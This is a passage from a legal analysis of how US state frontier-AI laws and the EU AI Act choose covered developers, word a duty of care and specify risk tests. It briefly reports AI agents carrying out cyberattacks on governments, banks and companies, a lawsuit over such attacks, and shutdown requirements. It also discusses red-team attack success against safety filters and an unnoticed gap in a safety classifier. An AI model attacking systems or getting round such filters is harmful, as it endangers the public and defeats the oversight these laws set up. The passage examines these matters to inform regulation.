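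Two of the texts dealt with models made from other models. Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. An earlier draft had set the line at 25% of the original model's compute, according to thezvi's blog post on the amendments, *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. A fixed number avoids a problem with the percentage. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, 25% would be 2.5 × 10^26, so a company could have used more than twice the frontier threshold on its changes without taking responsibility for them.

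Below those limits, the original developer was supposed to stay responsible, and thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* describes the bill that way. But the final text left a gap, because it counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy stripped of its safeguards for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The developer's duties over the original would still have applied, and a court might have corrected the error, but a drafter borrowing the clause should fix it.

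The first RAISE Act covered knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs to give it similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. The duties fell only on large developers, though, so the clause mainly reached companies that distilled their own flagship models into cheaper versions. The enacted laws have no equivalent clause, so a smaller version trained with fewer than 10^26 operations generally falls outside them, even when its developer is large and its abilities are close to the original's.

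Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the tier for systemic risk. The developer can present evidence that its model does not belong there, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Under the act's recitals, computing used to generate synthetic training data also counts toward the threshold. This matters for distillation, and the US texts do not address it.

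Only New York exempts universities. The first RAISE Act excluded accredited colleges and universities anywhere, to the extent that they were doing academic research. The final act exempts only those in New York State, along with Empire AI, the state's public computing consortium. A university in California that trained a frontier model and let researchers in New York use it would have no exemption. Many research universities take in more than $500 million a year, though few could afford to train a frontier model today.

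### Four invented developers

Suppose that computing costs 40 cents per 10^18 operations, and consider these four companies:

- A start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $80 million.
- A retailer with $2 billion in revenue fine-tunes another company's open model. The original took 3 × 10^26 operations and cost $120 million; the retailer adds 10^24 operations for $400,000.
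- A software firm distills that same open model into a smaller one of similar ability, using 1.5 × 10^25 operations costing $6 million.
- A bank with $30 billion in revenue trains its own small model with 10^24 operations.

| | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Outside: cost too low | Outside: cost too low | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
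| Retailer | Outside: fine-tuning too small | Outside: spent too little | Probably outside | Unclear |
| Software firm | Outside: too few operations | Has a frontier model, but is not a large developer | Outside | Outside |
| Bank | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties than any law now in force, but it would have bound none of the four. The enacted laws have no cost test, so they bind the start-up. The start-up must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. In the European Union, both the start-up and the software firm would exceed the 10^25 threshold for the presumption.

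As the bank's position shows, revenue matters only once a company has trained a frontier model or begun to. This answers one complaint about the revenue test. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written before the bill's final passage, warned that about 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million and that the law could reach thousands of them. Hardly any of those companies will train a frontier model. The essay itself expected most to license a model and customize it, so the retailer's case is the important one.

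### Does a fine-tuner inherit the original model's compute?

The enacted laws count the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so the retailer's version took 3.01 × 10^26 operations to train and is a frontier model. The retailer has arguably "trained" it too, since fine-tuning adjusts the weights.

The definition of a frontier developer in California and New York probably excludes the retailer. It covers a person who trains a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The retailer used 10^24 operations, one hundredth of that threshold. *More on SB 53* relied on the quoted words to conclude that companies fine-tuning someone else's model have no duties. A reader commenting on the essay asked why the original run should not count, since the statute's counting rule expressly includes it. The essay's reading is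 better, because the counting rule describes the model while the quoted words describe the person. But the developer definition refers back to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, and a court could decide that those include the counting rule.

Illinois's SB 315 leaves out the words about the person's own use. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", so a court could more easily add the original developer's computing operations to the retailer's. The retailer would then be a large frontier developer, and would have to publish a framework and commission a yearly audit, because it spent $400,000 adapting a model. Legislators probably did not intend this.

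The Californian wording also has a gap. If one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 4 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, at 1.3 × 10^26. But neither company used enough computing power to be a frontier developer, so nobody owes any duty for the model. The Illinois wording would probably cover the second company.

A drafter can solve both problems by counting the original training run only when the modification is large. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines take roughly this approach. A company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The second company's modification would exceed that threshold, and the retailer's would fall far below it.

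*More on SB 53* also raised the concern that the original developer might have to publish a new transparency report whenever an outsider substantially modified its model. SB 53's text gives little support for this, since the duty arises when a developer itself deploys the modified version. Still, it would do no harm to add the essay's proposed sentence stating that outsiders' changes create no new duties for the original developer.

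### Is size a good proxy for danger?

Governor Newsom (2024) made the best-known objection to compute thresholds in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that California might have to act alone.

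There is good evidence for the first point. The September 2025 committee analysis describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had generated computer designs for 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, though making any of them would have been a separate problem. The system was a specialized tool, far smaller than a frontier model, and none of the US texts would have covered it.

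General-purpose models have also become cheaper to train. The same analysis lists R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as an example of a modern frontier model. DeepSeek reported that the base model for R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A standard estimate allows six operations per parameter per token:

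6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek's R1, the committee's example of a frontier model, falls outside the law the committee was analyzing. Its total training compute is about a thirtieth of the US threshold and a third of the European one. Most of that compute went into the base model, and the later training that turned it into R1 added comparatively little. DeepSeek put the cost of the base model's final training run at under $6 million.

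In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on a draft of the report that shaped SB 53, the Institute for Law & AI supported thresholds but warned that more efficient training and distillation could make compute thresholds obsolete. The legislature accepted part of this point, acknowledging in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

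The main reply is that the threshold determines only who has to look for danger, and models below it may still be unsafe. New capabilities have usually appeared first in the largest models and later in cheaper ones. R1, for example, roughly matched a model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Duties on the largest developers can therefore give the public early warning of what smaller models will be able to do. This is a good defense of a disclosure law, whose purpose is to inform, but a weaker defense of a law that relies on developers' care to prevent harm, because an attacker can wait for the cheaper model.

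Newsom's argument about settings is less persuasive for these harms. Somebody might seek help with a pathogen from a general chatbot at home, which is not a high-risk environment, so rules tied to hospitals or banks would not cover that use.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and has no cost test. The biggest change was that the duties were lighter. This suggests that he never completely ruled out selecting models by size, at least when the law required little of their developers. Size still matters in his later proposals. In November 2026, after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and companies, a panel he had convened recommended requiring developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*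 (2026). In the same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, which is some evidence that the largest developers are still the right ones to regulate first.

### Alternatives to compute

A capability test would cover any model that can do specified dangerous things, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It measures the danger directly, so it would include small, efficient models that have these capabilities. But a developer could learn whether the law applies only by testing the finished model, so it would have to test every model, and it would have an incentive not to test thoroughly. The enacted laws use capability at a later stage. Compute and revenue determine which companies must have a framework, and the framework must then state the capability levels at which the company treats a model as a possible catastrophic risk.

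An entity-based rule selects companies instead of models. It could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, and cover everything that company builds, including distilled versions and models it uses only internally. This suits risks that come from how a company operates, such as poor security. The first RAISE Act's $100 million spending test was similar, though it counted only computing used to train frontier models. A spending test would cover a well-funded start-up without revenue, which the present laws treat as small, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. *More on SB 53* made the same criticism of the revenue test, observing that a model does not become safer because a lean start-up trained it.

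Specialized models need a separate test. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. A state could add a similar lower threshold, but it would also have to drop the requirement that a frontier model be designed for general output.

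The European design deals with the objection to compute thresholds better than any other already in use. Most developers can know in advance whether the law covers them because the threshold is a fixed number, and a regulator can exempt developers above it or cover developers below it. But this requires a regulator that can judge capabilities, and a developer below the threshold might face duties it had not planned for.

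### Who may change the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because efficient models fall below it and growth in computing pushes more and more ordinary models above it. Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, a law firm's guide, quotes a forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53's value will depend partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" current.

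SB 1047 would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update both compute thresholds by regulation every year from 2027, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost test, so a model as cheap to train as R1 would still not have been covered, however low the agency set the compute threshold.

The enacted state laws leave the thresholds to legislators. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed this power, according to the September committee analysis. The California Department of Technology must now recommend changes to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, invited public comments until June 1, 2026. The department may propose new definitions of a frontier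 model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favor measures of compute and spending over capability tests. The department must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

New York's new office will recommend updates starting in 2028, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency will do so starting in 2029. The New York office can also make rules to implement the act. These could explain how to count operations, or whether someone who fine-tunes a model must include those used in the original training run, but they could not change the number set in the statute. The first version of the RAISE Act gave no one the power to make updates. In the European Union, the Commission can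 amend the 10^25 figure.

The goal a law sets for updating its definition matters as much as who makes the update. SB 1047 required its agency to cover models that pose a significant risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires the department to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the frontier moves, the department could meet that requirement by recommending a higher threshold, and some models covered today would no longer be covered. Those models would be no less able to help with a weapon than before, and by then many more companies could afford to train them.

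## Writing the duty of care into the statute

After settling which developers and harms a law covers, a drafter must decide how safe those developers have to be. State legislators have tried three wordings since 2024: a duty of reasonable care, a ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk, and a duty to follow one's own safety framework.

### How SB 1047 arrived at "reasonable care"

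SB 1047 initially based a developer's duties on what its model could do. Under the early text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability meant the ability to enable mass casualties or similar harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without such a model. The developer also had to allow a margin for safety and for changes that other people might make to the model after training. A positive determination exempted the developer from most of the bill's duties for that model.

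Because the model did not yet exist, the bill let developers clear it by comparing it with another model. The developer had to expect the new model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already cleared, or than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The new model also had to have no greater general capability than the model it was compared with.

The April 16 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, but kept the same test. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith could still comply by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and not operating the model until it met the bill's other duties.

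By June, the exemption depended on "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability. The bill specified only that the phrase did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the June 18 hearing, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection. The Chamber argued that developers had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had decided whether the exemption applied. It called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models.

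That was an overstatement, because a developer that could not claim the exemption could still train its model if it met the bill's other duties, and it could apply for the exemption again after training. But the committee still removed the exemption. It agreed that developers could not sensibly judge a model before it existed, and it saw little point in exempting some large models from a bill based on the danger of large models.

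The committee then rewrote the bill around an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which made the main question how much danger a model's use or release would carry. Under earlier versions, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk. The committee consulted a dictionary and worried that "refrain" only required a developer to try its best, so it substituted "shall not".

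The August 15 amendments to SB 1047 introduced the "reasonable care" standard. Nathan Calvin explained the reasoning of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The group argued that the bill should focus on testing and reducing risk because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. It also said that reasonable care was already the most common standard in tort law.

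Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" shifted the standard from the result to the developer's conduct. If a developer runs every good test of whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, and the results conflict, it cannot offer reasonable assurance that the model is safe enough. It may still have taken reasonable care, provided it responded sensibly to the doubt. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z and an opponent of the bill, dismissed the August amendments as "window dressing", according to SC Magazine. The new wording would have helped a developer with uncertain results, but it offered less to one whose model was clearly dangerous, because the ban on release remained.

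### What the final bill required

SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, spread the duty of care over several clauses. Before training a model, a developer had to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. Before releasing the model or putting it to use, the developer had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm. Its safety protocol had to contain measures that would satisfy "the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk. No clause imposed that last duty in those words, so a court would have had to piece it together from the others. A drafter who borrows from SB 1047 should state the duty once, in its own sentence, and have the other clauses refer to it.

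The ban was a separate rule that prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". It also covered any use of the model other than training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. A company that used an unreleased model to write the company's own software would therefore have had to comply with the ban too.

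The ban did not mention what the developer knew, so read literally, it applied even to a developer that had taken every precaution and could not have discovered the danger. A court might well have read it more narrowly, since negligence law judges whether a risk is unreasonable by what people could have known at the time. A drafter can settle the point by adding "on the information the developer had or should have had".

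To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four factors:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- the quality and rigor of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks of critical harm

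The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". A developer could not win just by proving that it had followed a good protocol or been as careful as its rivals, and the attorney general could not win just by proving a lapse. *The T.J. Hooper* likewise treats industry custom as relevant but not conclusive.

The April draft contained an earlier version of this list, which a proposed state office would have used to write model jury instructions. One item on it was whether following the protocol might plausibly have prevented the particular harm. The final list omitted this item, but a plaintiff suing over an injury would still have had to prove causation.

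All four factors concern the developer's process. They omit the size of the danger, the cost of another safeguard and the benefits of the model, which the Hand test weighs. The factors also applied only to reasonable care, so a judge deciding whether a release had carried an "unreasonable risk" would have had no statutory factors to apply, even though the ban on such releases was the bill's strictest rule.

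### New York's ban on deployment

The first version of the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required "appropriate safeguards" to prevent such a risk. It did not use the word "care". As in SB 1047, the ban also covered a company's own use of its model, except for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance.

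A ban of this kind is easy to explain to the public. A company that follows a careful process still violates it if the remaining risk is unreasonable, while a careless company with a harmless model does not. But compliance depends on the meaning of "unreasonable", and the act did not define the word or list factors for judging it. Governor Hochul's complaint that the obligations were broad and not specific enough was strongest here.

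The word "create" adds a difficulty. Suppose one company has already released a downloadable model that can help a novice make a weapon. A second company with an equally dangerous model could argue that its own release would create hardly any new risk. If courts accepted this, one reckless release would weaken the rule for every later developer. SB 1047's ban gave this argument less support, because it applied if there "is" an unreasonable risk that the developer's own model will cause or enable harm.

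### The duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53 instead requires a large developer to comply with a framework that it writes itself, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including which capabilities it treats as dangerous and how it reviews safeguards before release. The Illinois General Assembly used the same verb in SB 315.

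New York's final wording is firmer. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" the same subjects. The attorney general could use the words "in detail" to challenge a framework that gives each subject a single vague sentence. But a detailed account of poor safeguards would still comply. Under any of the three laws, a company could plausibly write that it uses outside evaluators whenever its managers think it worthwhile.

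New York's final act mentions "due care" that is "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" only in its findings, the opening passage where a legislature explains its reasons. SB 53 has almost the same sentence in its findings, and SB 315 has no findings. A court may consult findings when the rest of a statute is ambiguous, but findings do not ordinarily create duties.

The section on violations in New York's act lets the attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. It does not list lack of care as a violation. The act preserves duties under other laws, so a developer can still face a negligence claim, but usually only after somebody has been hurt.

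### One developer under each wording

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. All of these texts would cover it. The company's biologists find that the model can guide a novice through most of the steps needed to make a lethal pathogen. A filter would block most of this help but cost $5 million and delay the release by two months.

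The company's framework requires only that staff give the model a multiple-choice biology test and that an executive consider the score. The company follows the framework and releases the model without the filter, and so far nobody has misused the model.

Under SB 1047 the company would very probably be in breach. The filter would have cost little compared with the danger, so leaving it out was a failure of care. The company followed its protocol faithfully, which counts in its favor, but the protocol was poor and the company ignored its own investigation's findings. If its rivals use such filters, that would also count against it. The weak protocol was itself a violation, because the bill required one whose measures would amount to reasonable care. The release probably broke the ban too. However, Calvin notes that the August amendments allowed civil penalties only for violations that caused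 harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. If the attorney general could not show either, the main remedy would have been a court order.

Under the first RAISE Act, the company would have broken the ban if a court found the risk unreasonable, and it had also failed to implement appropriate safeguards. Its best defense would have been the act's narrow causation wording, because a stranger's attack might not be a "probable consequence" of the release.

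Under the enacted laws, the company has kept its promise. If its framework addresses all ten subjects, it is probably not in violation even if the contents are weak. The biologists' finding might not even have to appear in the transparency report, which must summarize assessments made "pursuant to" the framework, because the framework did not call for their work. But the company would break the rule against materially false or misleading statements if it stated publicly that the model posed no serious biological risk. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would not apply, because the company knew of the finding.

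The next table adds two more companies. One promises an independent test and skips it, but its model turns out to be harmless. The other does everything a careful developer could, but its model is dangerous in a way that nobody could have found before release.

| Company | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | Enacted laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a serious risk, follows a weak framework | Breach of the care duty and probably of the ban | Breach of the ban if the risk is unreasonable, unless the causation wording excludes the harm | Probably no breach, if it publishes nothing misleading |
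| Skips a promised test, harmless model | Breach of the duty to implement its protocol, but not of the ban | Probably the same | Breach of the duty to follow its framework |
| Takes every care, undiscoverable danger | No breach of the care duty; unclear under the ban | Unclear under the ban | No breach |

The enacted laws would penalize the company with the harmless model but probably not the company that knowingly released a dangerous model. A legislature may accept this to get a rule that is easy to apply, but the rule gives lawyers a reason to advise their clients to promise less.

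### Is a care standard too vague?

Ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so a statute that repeats the standard adds little uncertainty about what they must do, though it also lets a public official enforce it. Critics usually complain that nobody can tell what reasonable care requires, and one quoted by SC Magazine asked, "Who evaluates this? A government board?" Under SB 1047, a court would have decided after the attorney general sued.

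The complaint is stronger against a ban on release. In a negligence case, the court looks back at one accident whose consequences it knows. To enforce a ban before any accident, a court would have to decide whether a future risk was acceptable, using estimates that could differ by a factor of ten. SB 1047 limited the danger of premature penalties but did not specify in advance how much risk a developer could accept.

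Others objected that the field had no settled practice for a court to consult. SC Magazine reports the argument that the bill was "premature" because AI had no standardized security frameworks. The Assembly committee disagreed, writing that the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The findings of SB 53 and the final RAISE Act now describe publishing a framework as an "industry best practice". This is good evidence that leading companies agree on having a framework, but not that they agree on how much risk is acceptable.

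A care standard can still work where practice is uneven. In the invented case, a court could see without an industry rulebook that the company had discovered a serious danger and rejected a cheap way of reducing it. The case would be harder if, for instance, the filter also blocked half of all legitimate medical research. The peer comparison would then matter more, though with so few frontier developers it might show only that all of them were equally lax.

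The most serious objection is that jurors would judge the developer in hindsight, after seeing the disaster. The April draft of SB 1047 contained a useful answer in its rule on when a developer had claimed the exemption unreasonably. A risk counted as reasonably foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. It also counted if the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes federal technical guidance, or one of several other expert bodies had identified it by then. A court could therefore look for a dated document instead of guessing what people knew.

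This rule disappeared along with the exemption. A drafter who revives it should add risks that the developer identified or should have identified. Otherwise, the first company to discover a danger could argue that it was unforeseeable because nobody else had written about it.

### Does a promise protect anyone?

Critics of the enacted laws object that a company can comply while promising very little. Supporters can reply that publication lets customers, journalists and legislators compare companies, and that a framework that ignores a required subject breaks the law. A weak framework may also become evidence of carelessness if the company is later sued for negligence. These pressures are real, but they depend on readers recognizing a weak framework and customers acting on what they read, and none of them would have required the invented company to install its filter.

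This approach also gives companies a reason to write vague promises. A promise to take "appropriate steps" is almost impossible to break, whereas anyone with the test results can check whether a company kept a promise to delay release whenever more than 10% of novices complete a dangerous task with the model's help. SB 1047 dealt with this by requiring the protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner", with enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The enacted laws have no such rule, and a legislature could add one without adopting a duty of care.

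Early in 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Under SB 53, the dispute was about what OpenAI had meant in its framework, whereas a care standard would have allowed the attorney general to ask whether the safeguards were necessary.

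A company can also change the framework it has promised to follow. The enacted laws require a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification "within thirty days" (New York's wording). They do not require the justification to be good, and no official can reject it. A company could therefore weaken its framework on June 1, release a model on June 2 and publish the new framework on July 1. The attorney general could argue that the old framework was binding until the company replaced it on its website, but the text is not clear on this. A drafter can close the gap by providing that no change takes effect until the developer publishes it, and that a change that reduces protection takes effect only after a further waiting period.

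Allowing changes makes sense because tests become outdated as models improve, and a company that could never revise its framework would put as little in it as possible. SB 1047 also let developers amend their protocols and gave them 30 days to publish the result, without requiring a justification. But weakening a protocol under SB 1047 would not have lowered the duty of care, whereas weakening a framework under the enacted laws lowers what the developer has to do.

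### Changes to company frameworks since January 2026

In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it considers necessary as its models become more capable. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version no longer committed Anthropic to do so regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the world could become less safe. The new version also separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

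Critics of the promise model predicted this kind of change, although the new reporting commitments may give outsiders more information than the old policy did. SB 53's rule on modifications may not have applied, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and described the scaling policy as voluntary. If that division holds, a company can limit the document that the state enforces to modest promises and remain free to change its more ambitious ones.

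The attorney general could respond that a voluntary safety policy may count as a framework whatever its title, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But this broad reading might lead companies to stop publishing voluntary policies. A drafter could instead require the statutory framework to include every current public commitment the company has made about catastrophic risk.

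### What would make a care standard clear

Care standards are uncertain mostly because they lack detail, and earlier drafts already contain much of the wording needed to add it.

| Element | Where to find it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Named risks | The definition of catastrophic risk in the enacted laws | A duty to reduce the risk as well as describe it |
| Comparison point | SB 1047's peer factor; the April draft's comparison with a world without covered models | A rule for when all the peers are lax |
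| Minimum measures | SB 1047's duties before training and release | A minimum amount of testing |
| Decision rule for release | The bans in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act | A meaning for "unreasonable" |
| Weight of recognized standards | "Implement" in SB 1047's April draft; "consider" in its final text | Legal credit for following a good standard |
| Evidence to keep | Test records under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act | The reasons for the decision to release |

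SB 1047 ended its list of critical harms with a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. A catch-all lets the law cover dangers nobody predicted, but a developer cannot test for a harm the statute does not identify. A drafter could apply the strict duty only to the listed harms and require developers to report any other serious danger they discover.

A developer needs to know whose conduct a court will compare with its own and what danger would have existed without its model. SB 1047's third factor addresses the first question. The April draft addressed the second by focusing on harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without access to any covered model. Because the baseline was a world without covered models, a developer could not have excused a dangerous release by pointing to an earlier one.

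The Assembly committee removed the phrase because, if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, its maker could argue that a person with a knife could have done the same. The comparison makes sense when a model provides information or assistance, because what matters then is how much it adds to what a criminal could already do. A drafter could limit the phrase to those cases and leave it out where the model itself does the harm.

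As minimum measures, SB 1047 required cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut down a model, a testing procedure that considered later modifications, and designated senior staff responsible for compliance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development. The final bill partly addressed the second criticism by limiting the requirement to training runs and copies the developer controlled. Whatever measures a statute lists, it should say that completing them does not by itself prove reasonable care, because otherwise they will become the whole duty.

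**Decision rule for release.** "Unreasonable risk" is easier to apply if the statute lists the factors to consider. A drafter could allow release only after a named senior officer has concluded in writing that the remaining risk is reasonable. The officer would have to consider the likelihood and size of the harm, the cost and effect of further safeguards, and the benefits that people would lose through delay. A numerical limit on risk would be clearer, but would give a false impression of precision until experts can estimate the probabilities more reliably. In the invented case, the executive would have had to explain in writing why a $5 million filter was not worth its cost.

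**Recognized standards.** The April draft of SB 1047 required most developers to "implement all covered guidance", including official guidance and industry best practices. That made the duty definite but could have bound developers to outdated or inconsistent advice. The final bill required them only to "consider" such material, and the enacted laws require them to describe how they incorporate it into their frameworks.

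As a middle course, a statute could presume that a developer took reasonable care if it followed a standard that the state has approved. The EU's AI Act similarly presumes that developers following an official European standard comply with the requirements it covers. The presumption of reasonable care should not apply if the developer knows of a serious risk that the standard does not address. Without that exception, the invented company could have defended itself by showing that it had used an approved multiple-choice test.

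**Evidence.** SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Such records protect careful developers from being judged in hindsight as much as they expose careless ones. The enacted laws set no general rule on keeping test records, though they do require developers to keep the original text of any redactions in their published documents for five years. SB 1047 also required each developer to assess the risk that following its protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. The developer could send that assessment to the attorney general up to 30 days after release, too late to affect the decision to release, so a new statute should require it before release.

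## Specifying risk assessments and tests

A developer can only guard against dangers it has looked for, so a drafter must also decide how much investigation to require and who chooses the tests. SB 1047 would have required developers to plan their tests before training began. The enacted state laws mostly require developers to describe the tests they choose. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest, setting rules for how to run an evaluation and who should run it.

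### The steps of a risk assessment

An assessment starts by naming the risk precisely enough to test. "A person with no laboratory training uses the model to produce a known pathogen" is a more useful description than "biological weapons", which is too broad. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it will treat the model as dangerous without added safeguards. It might set the threshold at 10% of novices completing a harmless task of similar difficulty with the model's help.

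Next, the developer tests the model, often with the safeguards switched off to find out what it could do for somebody who got around them. The size of the test matters. Suppose 20 novices attempt the task and all of them fail. If the true success rate were exactly 10%, the chance of seeing no successes would be

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

The trial therefore cannot confidently rule out that the model has reached the threshold. With 29 novices, the chance falls to about 4.7%, just under the 5% that researchers commonly accept. Both trials would satisfy a statute that required only "a trial with novices".

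The developer then evaluates its safeguards, usually by paying people to attack them. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, attackers learn from their failures, and the developer may ban them after the first few. The assessment therefore has to cover the whole defense, including how quickly the developer notices an attack.

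The developer uses those results to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. It also has to reassess after release, because users connect the model to new tools, attackers find new methods and safeguards fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier in a classifier that screens for dangerous requests. An assessment made at release would have assumed that the classifier worked.

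The table shows how much of this work each text requires.

| Step | SB 1047 | Enacted state laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the risk | Critical harms listed in the bill | Catastrophic risks listed in the statute | Four listed risks, plus a search for others |
| Set a threshold | None; asks if the model is "reasonably capable" of critical harm | Developer chooses and describes its own | Developer sets measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached |
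| Test the model | Required, with a plan before training | Developer describes its approach | Required, using state-of-the-art methods |
| Judge the safeguards | Reasonable care to implement appropriate ones | Developer describes its approach | Required, including tests of how well they work |
| Decide on release | No release at unreasonable risk | Developer describes how it reviews the evidence | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
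| Reassess | Every year | Yearly review of the framework | Throughout the model's life |

### SB 1047's test plan

The final SB 1047, as published by the California Legislature, required a written protocol before training began, and the protocol had to identify a testing procedure. The developer had to take reasonable care to evaluate whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and whether versions derived from it did.

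The second evaluation mattered because other people can change a model after its release. The bill defined "post-training modification" to include fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software. The protocol had to describe in detail how the tests dealt with such changes, and to address the possibility that someone would use the model to make dangerous modifications or to create another covered model.

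Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so for a company that planned to publish them, testing only the version with safeguards would hardly have been reasonable care. A company that kept the weights on its own servers could have concentrated on the changes it let customers make, though it would still have had to consider theft. But the bill did not specify how much effort developers had to put into modifying the model during testing. A drafter could set a minimum, for instance by requiring testers to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks using at least 1% of its original training compute.

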